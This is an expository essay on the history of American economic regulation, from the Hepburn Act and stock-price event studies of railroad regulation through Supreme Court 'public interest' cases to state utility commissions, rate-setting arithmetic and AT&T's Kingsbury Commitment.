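President Theodore Roosevelt made a stronger Commission a priority, and in June 1906 Congress passed the Hepburn Act almost unanimously, despite the economists' case for leaving rates alone. The act let the Commission declare an existing rate unreasonable and set a maximum in its place. In June 1910 Congress removed the phrase that the courts had used against the short-haul rule. It also let the Commission suspend a proposed rate increase while it investigated.

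Between 1887 and 1910, the burden of going to court shifted from the Commission to the railroads. Under the original Act, a company chose its rate, and the Commission had to persuade a judge to stop it. By 1910, the Commission could set a maximum rate, and a company that disagreed had to persuade a judge to overturn it. Railroads were common carriers and public highways at both dates, so the difference came from the powers Congress gave the Commission.

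### Making pipelines common carriers

The Hepburn Act contained one new public-interest declaration, a clause stating that oil pipeline companies "shall be considered and held to be common carriers". Congress was aiming at Standard Oil, which controlled the only practicable route from the oil fields east of California to the Atlantic. Standard Oil would carry a producer's oil only after buying it, more or less on its own terms, which let it claim that it carried only its own oil and served nobody else.

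The Commission ordered the pipeline companies to file their rates. They sued, and a federal Commerce Court blocked the order because it found the clause unconstitutional. In the *Pipe Line Cases* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling for all but one of the companies. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that Congress could "require those who are common carriers in substance to become so in form". He saw no taking of property, because the companies already carried everybody's oil to market and the Act only stopped them from insisting on buying it first.

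The exception was the Uncle Sam Oil Company, which piped oil from its own wells in Oklahoma to its own refinery in Kansas. Holmes compared it to a man pumping a pail of water from his well to his house. Chief Justice Edward White thought the clause did cover the company, but that Congress could not turn a purely private business into a public one without paying for it. Justice Joseph McKenna, dissenting in the main cases, relied on *Munn*, arguing that the elevator owners had chosen to open their business to the public before the state regulated it. No earlier case had forced an owner to begin serving the public.

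This clause created a legal power, which the Illinois declaration of 1870 had not done. The Commission's order depended on it, because some of the pipelines were not common carriers under state law. But the clause applied only to companies whose conduct already fitted the common-carrier label, much as Waite had found the elevators public "by the facts". It also helped independent producers less than might have been expected. Holmes recorded that Standard Oil had responded to the Act by rearranging its lines so that the common-carrier sections ended at insignificant places, where only Standard Oil had a market or equipment to receive the oil.

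### How an event study works

Historians have long disagreed about whom the Interstate Commerce Act helped. In the traditional account, it protected shippers from monopoly. Revisionists, among them Gabriel Kolko in a 1965 book, argued that the railroads welcomed regulation because it helped them keep prices up. Their private cartels kept collapsing when members secretly cut rates, and a federal ban on secret rates might prevent those cuts.

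Freight rates alone do not settle the dispute, because short-haul rates fell after 1887 and long-haul rates rose somewhat, which gives each side some evidence. Strong demand could also have pushed up long-haul rates. Economists therefore turned to share prices, which should reflect how investors expected the Act to affect profits.

What an event study measures is the abnormal return, the gap between a share's actual return when some news arrives and the return that the rest of the market would predict. Gilligan and colleagues estimated that shares in the trunk lines, the railroads running east towards New York, moved about 1.66 times as much as industrial shares. They also estimated a constant of minus 1.9 percentage points a month. Suppose that in some month industrial shares return 2% more than short-term lending, and that nothing else relevant changes. The calculation then runs as follows:

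- Expected return above short-term lending: 1.66 × 2 − 1.9 = 1.4%
- Actual return above short-term lending (an invented figure): 5%
- Abnormal return: 5 − 1.4 = 3.6%

Railroad shares also moved for many unrelated reasons, and the standard error measures this noise. If it is 3.1 points, an abnormal return of 3.6% is hard to distinguish from chance, as is any return below about 6%.

### The short-haul rule and railroad profits

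Gilligan and colleagues used monthly data for 1884 to 1888 on 29 railroad stocks in five groups, plus an index of coal-mining companies, which shipped over short hauls. They controlled for industrial share prices, bank activity, iron production and the general price level. They examined the *Wabash* ruling, which few people had expected, and the Commission's first proceedings on the short-haul rule. The table gives the abnormal returns in per cent, with standard errors in brackets.

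| Shares | *Wabash*, October–November 1886 | First short-haul proceedings, April–May 1887 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | 9.1 (4.7) | 6.7 (4.8) |
| Trunk lines | 3.3 (3.1) | 7.7 (3.1) |
| Iowa lines | 0.2 (2.6) | 2.1 (2.6) |
| Southern lines | 10.0 (3.1) | 0.1 (3.1) |
| Western lines | 1.2 (2.5) | 3.4 (2.6) |
| Mainly short-haul lines | 1.5 (2.9) | 2.6 (2.9) |

Every estimate is positive, which suggests that investors expected both railroads and short-haul shippers to gain. A crude calculation puts the railroads' gain at $461.3 million. But only two of the ten railroad estimates are more than twice their standard error, so the evidence that railroads in general gained is weaker than the positive signs suggest.

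Gilligan and colleagues explain how a rule against overcharging small towns could have raised railroad profits. The Wabash company charged 25 cents from Gilman, where it had a monopoly, and 15 cents from Peoria, where it had rivals. To comply, it could cut the Gilman rate to 15 cents, raise the Peoria rate to 25, or set both somewhere in between. Every cent it cut from the Peoria rate would now also cost it a cent on its Gilman traffic, so it had a reason to stop undercutting its rivals at Peoria. Its rivals were in the same position, so long-haul rates could rise without any agreement among the companies. If they rose enough, the gain would exceed the loss on short hauls.

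Gilligan and colleagues found no sign that the railroads with the least stable cartels gained most from the Act, as they should have if it had worked by propping up cartels. Railroads with more revenue for each dollar of capital, which they took as a sign of short-haul monopoly, gained more. Those in regions with valuable farmland, where farmers had more influence over state regulators, gained less. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it compares only five groups of railroads on three characteristics.

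*Wabash* is also a hard event to interpret. The ruling made a federal law more likely, but it also freed railroads from state control of interstate rates. Shares could have risen for the second reason alone, even if investors disliked the prospect of a federal commission.

In a later version of the research, *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice*, Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1990) again found gains from the Act's impending passage, but the other result changed. They reported that the Commission's early short-haul rulings had reduced some of the railroads' gains, and conceded that this did not fit the idea that the short-haul rule was an important part of early regulation. They still concluded that the Act had served several interests at once.

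### Restraint or protection

The clearest support for the revisionists comes from Prager (1989), *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*. Prager found that railroad shares rose significantly when the Act passed and fell after court decisions in the 1890s severely restricted the Commission's powers. If regulation had mainly restrained the railroads, investors should have reacted the opposite way both times.

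Prager concluded that the railroads had welcomed regulation as a way to enforce cartel-like agreements. The share prices are better evidence that the railroads welcomed regulation than that they wanted it for this purpose. Share prices would have followed the same pattern if the short-haul rule had raised long-haul rates without any cartel, because railroads would still have gained from the rule and lost when judges weakened it. The Act also banned pooling, which had been the cartels' main tool.

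Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, gives a reason for caution about all such work. Binder tested twenty major regulatory changes since 1887 with both monthly and daily data, and found that effects were surprisingly hard to detect because investors had generally anticipated the announcements. Suppose a law will add 10% to a railroad's value, and investors already think it 80% likely to pass. The share price will have risen by 8% beforehand, and passage will add only about 2%, which is well within ordinary noise. A study that finds no effect on announcement day is therefore weak evidence that a law did nothing. This is less of a problem for studies that do find a reaction, although their results depend heavily on having chosen the right dates.

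The restraint account fits the years after 1910 much better. Mullin's *Railroad Revisionists Revisited* (2000) examines 1910 to 1917, when the Commission repeatedly refused rate increases although the railroads' costs were rising. Several refusals brought shareholders statistically significant and economically meaningful losses. When the federal government took over the railroads in December 1917 to coordinate wartime traffic, railroad shares made large abnormal gains. Investors apparently preferred government operation to the Commission's control of rates.

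According to Schiffman (2001), in *Political-Legal Institutions and the Railroad Financing Mix, 1885-1929*, average rates fell by 0.34% a year from 1910 to 1916 while the general price level rose by 4.8% a year. Over six years that would reduce the purchasing power of a given rate by about a quarter. Total dividends shrank by 2.8% a year, after growing by 9.7% a year in the previous decade. Schiffman calculates that dividends would have been significantly higher if rates had kept up with inflation. The Commission was not the only cause, since taxes also rose quickly and a financial magazine in 1914 blamed recent dividend cuts partly on floods, droughts, wages and safety equipment.

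Prager and Mullin can both be right, because the Interstate Commerce Commission had powers in 1912 that it lacked in 1887. At first it could make railroads publish their rates but could not lower those rates, which may well have suited the companies. After 1906 it could deny them revenue, and it did. If the revisionists made a mistake, it was to interpret the later history through the origins of the Act.

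Shareholders did less well under federal control than their reaction in 1917 might suggest. The government's agreement with the companies in effect fixed their profits at the low level of the previous three years, and dividends averaged 3.84% of the book value of the stock, compared with 4.57% from 1910 to 1916. Operating costs rose by 24% a year. Congress returned the lines to private operation on 1 March 1920 under a new statute that required the Commission to set rates that would give the railroads as a whole a fair return, and allowed them to pool traffic with the Commission's approval.

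## Courts and the limits of legislative declarations, 1892 to 1941

*Munn* left open whether legislatures or judges decide which businesses are public. Railroads seldom raised the question, because their charters and the land they had taken made them public whoever decided. The cases that raised it involved grain elevators, fire insurers, landlords, a meat packer, ticket brokers, an ice company and a grocer. According to Macey and Richardson, Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, told students the struggle would be over whether such cases were exceptions to a rule against intervention or examples of a situation that justified it.

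### Grain elevators and fire insurance

In 1888 New York set a maximum charge of five-eighths of a cent a bushel for lifting and weighing grain in cities of at least 130,000 people. Illinois had declared its elevators public, but New York set the price without doing so. That September Talman Budd, who managed an elevator in Buffalo, charged a cent a bushel to unload 51,000 bushels from a lake steamer, for a total of $510. The legal maximum was about $319. A jury convicted Budd, and the court fined him $250.

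In *Budd v. New York* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the act, with three justices dissenting. Justice Blatchford adopted the state court's description of the trade, in which about 120 million bushels of grain reached Buffalo from the West each year and could hardly get from the lake ships to the canal boats without the elevators. New York therefore won on the same ground as Illinois, without a legislative declaration. Blatchford also wrote that judges could review rates set by a commission, as in the Minnesota milk case, but not rates set by a legislature. The Court abandoned that distinction six years later in *Smyth v. Ames*.

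Justice David Brewer dissented, arguing that the majority had confused public use with public interest. The state may build highways, he reasoned, so a company that builds one is doing the state's work and must accept the prices the state sets. But the public has an interest in almost all property. His example was the only store in a small village, whose prices, stock and opening hours matter to everyone who lives there. If that interest were enough, a state could set the price of meat and boots. Brewer added that anyone with money can break a monopoly that no law protects, in this case by building another grain elevator. That is true in the long run, but a new elevator would not have been ready in time to help a shipper whose wheat was already at the dock.

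Two years later, in *Brass v. Stoeser* (1894), the Court upheld price control in a business where there was no monopoly. North Dakota had declared every building that handled grain for profit a public warehouse and had capped storage charges. About 600 elevators stood along one railroad in the state, and the defendant had two rivals at the same station. The Court held that it was up to lawmakers to consider how these conditions differed from Chicago's.

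In *German Alliance Insurance Company v. Lewis* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the doctrine to a business that did not depend on physical property. A 1909 Kansas law required fire insurers to file their rates and allowed a state superintendent to raise or lower them. The superintendent soon ordered a 12% cut on ordinary commercial risks. The company argued that the state had no right to set the price of insurance because it was a private contract and nobody had a right to demand a policy.

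Justice McKenna rejected the argument. Insurance spreads the loss from one fire over many people, so an insurer's solvency matters to far more people than the two parties to a contract. Every state already regulated insurers in some way, and McKenna thought this agreement could not be accidental. The Kansas law, as the Court summarised it, contained no declaration of public interest either, so McKenna inferred that interest from decades of legislation.

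### Wartime rents

During the First World War, government workers crowded into Washington and housing ran short. In 1919 Congress passed an act declaring that rental housing in the city was affected with a public interest. Congress also declared as fact that the war had caused an emergency that endangered public health and hampered the government's work. Tenants could stay after their leases ended if they kept paying rent, and a commission could decide what rent was reasonable. The act was to last two years.

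In *Block v. Hirsh* (1921), the Supreme Court upheld a rent control law for Washington, D.C., by five votes to four. Justice Holmes wrote that a legislature's declaration about public conditions that it has a duty to know deserves great respect. Judges did not have to accept such a declaration, but in this case the housing shortage was common knowledge.

Congress then extended the act twice. The owners of the Chastleton, a large apartment building, challenged an order reducing its rents, arguing that the emergency was over. In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924) Holmes, again writing for the Court, held that a law which depends on an emergency can cease to be valid when the emergency ends, and that a court need not accept a declared fact that is obviously no longer true. The justices sent the case back so that a lower court could hear evidence about housing in Washington at the time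 of the commission's order.

In 1919 Congress had declared housing a public matter and had also described conditions in one city. Holmes treated the description as something that witnesses and figures could disprove, even if it had been accurate when Congress made it.

### Kansas and the packing house

Kansas made the broadest declaration of the period. After a coal strike in late 1919, its legislature met in special session and declared several industries to be affected with a public interest: the manufacture of food and clothing, the production of fuel, the transport of all three, and public utilities and common carriers. It also created a three-judge Court of Industrial Relations, which could set wages and other terms if a dispute in one of these industries endangered public peace or health. Employers had to pay the wages it set. Workers could resign individually, but they faced a fine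 or prison if they went on strike.

The Wolff Packing Company slaughtered hogs and cattle in Topeka, with 300 employees and sales of $7 million a year. After it cut wages, the meat cutters' union complained in January 1921, and the industrial court ordered increases that cost the company more than $400 a week. A commissioner appointed by the Kansas Supreme Court reported that the company had lost $100,000 the year before and that there was too little evidence of an emergency. The Kansas judges rejected the report and enforced the order.

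The case reached Washington as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chas. Wolff Packing Company v. Court of Industrial Relations* (1923). Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, sorted the businesses that courts had called public into three classes:

- Businesses that operate under a public grant of privileges, which obliges them to serve anyone who asks. Railroads, other common carriers and public utilities belong here.
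- A few occupations that the law had treated as exceptional since early times, such as inns, cabs and grist mills.
- Businesses that were private at first but had come to have a "peculiar relation to the public". Chicago's grain elevators and fire insurance were in this class.

Food could only fit the third class, and Taft held that a legislature's "mere declaration" did not settle whether it did. Judges would always examine the circumstances said to have changed a private business into a public one. The state's lawyers had argued that courts usually accepted a legislature's word when it took land for a public use or taxed for a public purpose. Taft answered that an owner whose land is taken receives full payment, and that a state may tax to support almost any enterprise it chooses to run. An owner whose prices the state controls receives no payment, so he thought the test should be stricter.

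He noted that in nearly all the third-class cases, the public had depended on an essential service and had faced excessive charges or arbitrary treatment. But no one had a monopoly on food in Kansas. Wolff competed with packers across the country, and earlier food laws had dealt with health and inspection, never with wages or prices.

Taft nevertheless declined to decide whether meat packing was a public business, because he thought the order was invalid either way. Calling a business public does not determine which controls are allowed. Price controls may be justified where there is a danger of monopoly, but wage controls need their own justification.

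Kansas said it acted to keep food production going. Taft cited *Munn* against the state. Waite had written there that owners grant the public an interest in their property only while they keep it in public use, and that they may withdraw that grant. Taft reasoned that a railroad that accepts a franchise cannot simply stop running, but a packing company may close whenever it likes, so Kansas could not force the company and its workers to continue on terms set by the state.

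The state also relied on *Wilson v. New* (1917), in which the Court had let Congress temporarily fix railroad wages to prevent a national strike. Taft distinguished that case partly because Congress had recognised the emergency, whereas in Kansas a subordinate body had predicted one. The Kansas Supreme Court had conceded that closing this small plant would not greatly inconvenience the state.

Taft called Kansas's classification of food as a public business doubtful but did not decide the question, so the ruling is narrower than a refusal to allow that classification. He also admitted that a working rule was hard to state. The third class illustrates the difficulty, since a business belongs in it if it has a peculiar relation to the public, and judges must decide case by case which relations are peculiar. In 1925 the Court also struck down the industrial court's order on working hours.

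### Theatre tickets, job agencies and ice

In 1922 New York's legislature declared that the price of admission to theatres, games and other public shows was affected with a public interest, and it forbade ticket brokers to charge more than 50 cents above the printed price. Offenders risked a year in prison or a $250 fine. An early challenge failed because the Supreme Court upheld the rule that brokers needed a licence, without ruling on the price cap. According to Variety's *Ticket Case—and Opinions* (1927), the other brokers then gave up, but Dave Marks of the Tyson agency spent more than $20,000 to take the question back to the Court.

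In *Tyson & Brother v. Banton* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four for the ticket broker. Justice George Sutherland treated ticket brokers as an appendage of the theatres, so the question became whether a state could set prices for all public shows. He accepted that states may license a business, keep order in it and protect morals. But he considered price-setting a greater intrusion, allowed only if the public had something close to a right in the business. He read Chief Justice Waite's broad definition of public interest in *Munn v. Illinois* as limited to facts like those of that case, which concerned Chicago grain elevators. He thought the rent laws had survived only because they were temporary responses to grave emergencies.

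Sutherland then reasoned that since a state could not normally fix the price of food or the rent of a house, which people need more than a play, it could not fix the price of a play. But Taft had left the question about food open four years earlier, and Sutherland treated it as settled.

The decision's effects spread beyond New York. The Ohio Attorney General soon cited it for the general proposition that places of amusement were not public enough for price control. In *Ribnik v. McBride* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a state could license employment agencies but struck down New Jersey's control of their fees. The next year it stopped Tennessee from fixing the price of petrol.

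Holmes dissented in *Tyson* and called the public-interest test little more than a fiction. He argued that a state legislature may do what it sees fit unless a constitution expressly forbids it (briefly quoted in Gordon, *Tyson & Brother v. Banton*).

The elevator laws had protected customers from sellers, but an Oklahoma law let an established seller use a public-interest declaration against a rival. In 1925 the state's legislature declared the making and selling of ice to be a public business and required a licence to enter the trade. The state could refuse a licence if existing plants met the demand. The New State Ice Company, which had a licence, sued a competitor named Liebmann, who was building a plant in Oklahoma City without one. In *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* (1932), Sutherland and five other justices held that ice was an ordinary trade and that Oklahoma could not shut newcomers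 out of it.

Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. Ice was a necessity in Oklahoma's climate for households without refrigerators, and he thought the legislature could reasonably believe that duplicate plants wasted money and eventually raised prices. He doubted that the plan was wise but wanted one state to be free to try it.

### *Nebbia* and *Olsen*

In 1932 New York's dairy farmers were selling milk for much less than it cost them to produce. A legislative committee worked for almost a year, heard 254 witnesses and produced a 473-page report. In April 1933 the legislature created a Milk Control Board that could set minimum and maximum prices. The act also declared milk a business affecting the public health and interest, but only until 31 March 1934.

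The board fixed the store price at nine cents a quart. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts of milk and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, which made the bread free, and a court convicted him. Nebbia argued that a state could control prices only in a public utility, a business with a franchise or a monopoly. Justice Owen Roberts agreed that the milk trade was none of these but upheld the law.

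Justice Roberts wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934) that the old phrase "affected with a public interest" meant only that a state had adequate reason to control a business under its police power, and that there was "no closed class" of such businesses. Due process required that a law not be unreasonable, arbitrary or capricious, and that its methods have a real and substantial relation to its aim. Price control had to meet the same test as any other regulation.

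Roberts claimed that *Munn* had never meant more than this and that Munn & Scott could not fairly be called a monopoly. He played down Waite's long account of nine firms agreeing on their prices every year. *Brass v. Stoeser*, which involved 600 competing elevators, supported his reading better.

Justice James McReynolds, writing for the four dissenters, doubted that higher grocery prices would raise farmers' incomes and pointed out that someone with less than nine cents could no longer buy a quart of milk from a willing grocer. The New York law was meant to keep thousands of small sellers from charging too little, whereas the Illinois law in *Munn* was meant to keep a few powerful ones from charging too much.

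All four dissenters had been in the *Tyson* majority. Charles Evans Hughes, who had replaced the fifth member of that majority, Taft, voted to uphold the milk law. But the change of personnel does not fully explain the decision, since Hughes and Roberts had both voted against Oklahoma's ice law two years earlier. They may have thought that setting a price was less serious than closing a trade to newcomers, or the Depression may have changed their minds. President Roosevelt's appointments cannot explain the decision, because he made none until 1937.

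*Nebbia* left room to argue that New York had won because its committee had proved its case. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled out that argument in *Olsen v. Nebraska* (1941). Nebraska limited a private employment agency's fee to 10% of a worker's first month's pay, and defended the limit by pleading that the business was "vitally affected with a public interest". Nebraska's highest court had followed *Ribnik* and struck the limit down.

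Justice William Douglas reversed that judgment, overruled *Ribnik* and wrote that *Nebbia* had discarded the public-interest test. The agencies said that competition from free public employment offices had already ended excessive fees. Douglas answered that Nebraska did not have to prove that the abuse continued, and that the state should judge whether the law was wise. Gordon (1986), in *Olsen v. Nebraska Ex Rel. Reference & Bond Association*, traces this view to the earlier dissents by Holmes and Brandeis.

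Field had warned in 1877 that labeling a business public would let states control the price of anything. By 1941 states could do so, within loose limits, without the label, so a legislature that wanted to control prices gained nothing in court by using it. Texas nonetheless applied the label to social media platforms in 2021.

### Judges or legislatures

The argument for judicial review is strongest where a legislature's declaration would otherwise be accepted as its own proof. Taft saw, much as the elevator owners had in *Munn*, that freedom of contract could not survive if a legislature could make any ordinary trade public by saying so and public status then allowed every kind of control. Oklahoma's ice law raises a practical concern too, because companies already in a trade have a motive to ask for a declaration that keeps rivals out, and the people it harms may be hard to organise. Liebmann,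 with one unfinished ice plant, had little hope of persuading a legislature, but a court had to hear the case.

Supporters of legislative choice could point out that judges had let states control the price of storage in competitive grain elevators and of fire insurance, but not of theatre tickets, petrol or help in finding a job. Taft and Sutherland both admitted that they could not exactly define the category of businesses affected with a public interest. The Constitution does not mention prices, and it is not obvious why they should have special protection when a state may order a farmer to quarantine a sick herd, which can cost the farmer far more than a price limit. A legislature can hear hundreds of witnesses and repeal a law that fails, while a constitutional ruling against one state's law binds every state.

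The legislatures had the better case on which businesses are public, because forty years of decisions had not produced a test that a lawyer could apply in advance. Judges did better on questions of fact. A court can find out whether a city is short of housing without choosing a housing policy, so the failure of Taft's three classes is not evidence that *Chastleton* was wrong.

### The protection that firms kept

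In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Court cited *Chastleton* and confirmed that a business could still try to show that the facts behind a law no longer existed. After *Olsen*, though, the business had to prove its case, and courts gave the legislature the benefit of the doubt.

Roberts's ban on arbitrary and discriminatory laws also had some force. New York's milk law let dealers without a well-known brand sell a cent below the others, but only if they had been in business since before 10 April 1933. In *Mayflower Farms v. Ten Eyck* (1936) the Court struck down that cut-off date because New York had given no good reason to favour older dealers over newer ones. A year earlier, in *Baldwin v. Seelig*, it had stopped New York from keeping out milk that a dealer had bought in Vermont for less than New York's minimum price. That ruling rested on Congress's power over interstate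 commerce, so it would have applied no matter how strong the public interest in the milk business was.

An ordinary business also kept its freedom to close. *Nebbia* concerned the price a grocer had to charge for milk, and Roberts did not suggest that New York could force the grocer to keep selling it. Public utilities had given up much of that freedom when they accepted their franchises. In exchange, they kept the stronger right under *Smyth v. Ames* to ask a court for a fair return, which a grocer or an employment agency could not claim.

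## Electricity, gas and telephone companies, 1907 to 1944

Munn & Scott and the Wolff Packing Company went to court to stop states from treating them as public businesses. Some electricity and telephone companies asked for that status, because states could protect them from competition in return for control over their prices.

### Insull's case for state regulation

Samuel Insull ran the Chicago Edison Company and in 1898 was president of the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body. In a speech to its members that June, he proposed that a single company should have exclusive control of each territory and that public bodies should fix its prices at "cost plus a reasonable profit" (reprinted in Bradley 2010, *The Insull Speech of 1898*).

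The argument started from the cost of capital. Power companies needed a lot of expensive plant relative to their annual sales, so interest was by far their largest cost. Lenders charged more when two companies competed, because either might fail. The rivals usually merged, and customers then paid for both the duplicate plant and the expensive loans. Insull predicted that a company protected from competition would borrow more cheaply and that its prices would fall as a result.

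Insull also wanted to prevent public ownership. Reformers in many cities wanted city-run power plants, which Insull described as a step towards "municipal socialism". Most other heads of electricity companies opposed price control at first, according to Bradley, a free-market critic of the alliance between utilities and regulators. Gas companies had already tried something similar. By Bradley's account, the Boston Gas Company wrote most of the draft of the 1885 Massachusetts act that created a board of gas commissioners.

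### The first state commissions

Cities did most of the regulating until 1907. A power company needed a city's permission, called a franchise, to run wires along its streets, and many cities gave franchises to several companies at once. Geddes, in *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* (1992), describes two opposing accounts of the result, one in which cities got torn-up streets, bankrupt companies and bribed officials, and another in which competition kept prices close to costs.

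Power stations were also outgrowing cities. Alternating current could travel much farther than direct current, so one large plant could supply many towns. Lyon and Wilson (2012) calculate in *Capture or contract?* that by 1917 a plant of efficient size could serve about a third of the people in an average state. The owner of such a plant had to deal with many city councils, any of which could demand a bribe or impose very low rates once the plant was built.

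Wisconsin and New York passed landmark laws on utility regulation in 1907. In New York, Governor Charles Evans Hughes replaced a two-year-old gas and electricity commission with stronger commissions. Wisconsin's law became the model for other states. It let a state commission fix rates and control new plant and the sale of shares and bonds. A new company needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity" to enter the market. The commission could also convert a company's existing franchise into one with no end date, which a city could terminate only by buying the company's assets. Geddes counts 27 more states that passed similar laws by 1914.

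These laws set up the public-utility bargain, in which a company got an exclusive territory in exchange for controlled prices and a duty to serve. People who propose to regulate AI companies as utilities usually have this bargain in mind. Illinois had capped the grain elevators' prices without giving them anything in return. Wisconsin's certificate kept out rivals, much as Oklahoma's ice licence later did, but there was a better reason to keep them out of electricity. Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. A second set of wires down the same street is a waste, whereas ice plants had no comparable network to duplicate.

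### How a commission sets rates

A commission first works out how much revenue the company needs in a year:

revenue = operating cost + allowed return × invested capital

Suppose a power company spends $60 million a year on fuel, wages, taxes and wear on its equipment, and has $200 million invested in plant. Half of that money came from lenders, who charge 5%, and half from shareholders, for whom the commission allows 9%. The average return is 7%, so the calculation is:

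- Return on capital: 7% × $200 million = $14 million
- Required revenue: $60 million + $14 million = $74 million
- Average price, if the company sells one billion kilowatt-hours: 7.4 cents each

A regulated utility earns no profit on fuel or wages, since customers only repay those costs. Its profit comes from capital, which gives it a reason to build too much. If it is allowed a 9% return and shareholders would have accepted 8%, a new $20 million substation, half of it funded by shareholders, gives them $100,000 a year more than they needed. Economists call this the Averch–Johnson effect, after the two who described it in 1962.

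Recent data show that electricity and gas companies build more when regulators allow generous returns. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) covers four decades of rate decisions for major American companies. When the gap between the return regulators allowed shareholders and the return shareholders were estimated to require widened by one percentage point, companies owned 3% to 4% more capital. The paper estimates the total excess cost to customers at about $7 billion a year over three decades, mostly from the high returns themselves and little from the extra building. The estimates range widely, from $3 billion to $11 billion, because nobody can observe the return that shareholders require, so researchers and regulators have to estimate it.

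Companies also chose when to ask for new rates. They asked quickly when the cost of capital rose and kept the old rates when it fell.

### Who gained from state regulation

In 1962 the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland published the first statistical test of whether state commissions lowered electricity prices. They compared states with and without commissions in the early 1920s, when about a third had none, and allowed for income, city population, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydroelectric power. Prices in the two groups differed by less than 5%, which could easily have been chance. Most economists had assumed without checking that regulation lowered prices substantially. The economist Sam Peltzman describes the study in Chicago Booth Review (1993).

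Stigler and Friedland's published estimate of regulation's effect on prices was wrong because they had coded regulated states as 10 when the calculation needed 1, and had used common logarithms instead of natural ones. If regulation cut prices by 25%, for example, the estimate in common logarithms should be about −0.125, the logarithm of 0.75. Coding regulated states as 10 divides this by ten, to −0.0125, which looks like a cut of only about 1%. Peltzman reports that the corrected calculation puts prices in regulated states about a quarter lower and output more than half higher, though the result is still statistically weak.

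The states that created commissions early already differed from the others, so even the corrected comparison does not show that commissions lowered prices. Gregg Jarrell's *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry* (1978) compared states that adopted regulation between 1912 and 1917 with those that did so later. In Geddes's summary of the results, the early states had prices 45% lower, profits 30% lower and output per person 25% higher before regulation, after allowing for differences in cost and demand. The switch to state regulation was then associated with a 25% rise in average price and a 40% rise in average profit. Jarrell concluded that companies had sought regulation where competition hurt them most.

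Those figures can explain why regulated states looked cheap in the 1920s. If the price in the late states was 100, the early states started at 55, and regulation raised their price by 25% to about 69, which was still almost a third lower. Lyon and Wilson describe Jarrell's finding a little differently, saying that prices in the early states fell more slowly than in other states.

A price rise does not prove that the companies had captured their regulators. Investors might have refused to build without protection from city councils, in which case higher prices could have paid for capacity that customers wanted. Several later studies lend support to this explanation:

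- Hausman and Neufeld (2002) used companies' bond data for 1910 to 1919 in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*. They found that state regulation did reduce borrowing costs, as Insull had predicted, but only slightly. Output was higher in regulated states.
- Knittel (2006), in *The Adoption of State Electricity Regulation*, estimated what made a state more likely to adopt regulation in any given year. Shortages of generating capacity and a low share of homes with electricity both did, which suggests that residents' interests played a part.
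- Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, found that the timing fitted the protection of existing investment from corrupt officials better than a contest for monopoly profits.

These studies of timing show why states adopted regulation, but not whether it worked. Lyon and Wilson therefore looked at what companies built afterwards, using census data for every fifth year from 1902 to 1937. Companies should have built more if commissions had made investment safer, and less if commissions had helped them restrict supply and keep prices high.

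Lyon and Wilson compared each state with itself over time and estimated that state regulation cut the five-year growth of private companies' capacity by 46 percentage points. Growth averaged 120% in states without regulation. A simpler comparison that ignored lasting differences between states found almost no effect. They calculated that without regulation the average regulated state would have had 75% more capacity in 1937, and California 195% more. The 1937 figures compound an uncertain estimate over many years, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

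Merged companies may have needed fewer spare generators, but that would not explain why, as Lyon and Wilson found, output growth slowed too. Their result need not contradict Hausman and Neufeld's, since a state's output can be high but growing slowly. On balance, the evidence suggests that the companies gained more than their customers did. Insull was right that protection would make borrowing cheaper, but the saving was too small to have lowered prices much.

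### Vail and the Kingsbury Commitment

Theodore Vail became president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which owned the Bell telephone system, in 1907. The company had lost its early monopoly when Alexander Graham Bell's patents began to expire in 1893. By 1907 its market share had fallen from 95% to 49% and its return on investment from 46% to 8%, according to *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum* (Pai, 2013). Pai, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave the speech to warn against deals of this kind.

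Vail based his argument more on the network than on the cost of capital. A telephone is more useful the more people it can reach, and in a town with two unconnected systems, businesses had to rent two telephones. Vail wanted one system for the whole country and accepted public control as a substitute for competition, as long as the regulators were independent and fair. Meanwhile, AT&T bought independent telephone companies and, in 1909, a stake of about 30% in Western Union, the main telegraph company.

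The Justice Department responded with an antitrust suit. On 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, wrote to the attorney general, James McReynolds, who would later write the *Nebbia* dissent. The letter, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, made three promises:

- AT&T would sell its shares in Western Union.
- It would stop buying competing telephone companies. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* describes a narrower promise, to stop when the Interstate Commerce Commission objected.
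- It would connect independent companies to its long-distance lines.

In return, the government settled its suit and did not try to break up the company. President Woodrow Wilson wrote that he was pleased AT&T should "volunteer" to adapt to competition (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913), although the company had made this early voluntary commitment under threat of litigation.

AT&T largely kept its word. It sold the Western Union shares, though Pai argues that it gave up little by doing so because telegraph lines could not carry a competing telephone service. It also connected the independents. The financier George Perkins explained in an interview that month that they had to provide the lines from their own exchange to the nearest Bell long-distance switchboard (*Interview with George Perkins, December 1913*, Jane Addams Digital Edition). According to Pai, a connected company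 also had to use AT&T's long-distance lines wherever it could, so it had little reason to help build a rival network.

AT&T's promise to limit its purchases of competitors lost its force because the government reinterpreted it. In 1914 the attorney general allowed competing local exchanges to merge, even when one of them belonged to Bell, according to History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted*. From 1917 AT&T could buy a competitor if it sold the same number of telephones to other independents. Companies swapped territories until each had a local monopoly. The independents, which had at first called the commitment "a gift from Santa Claus Bell", survived, but customers in many towns lost their choice of company.

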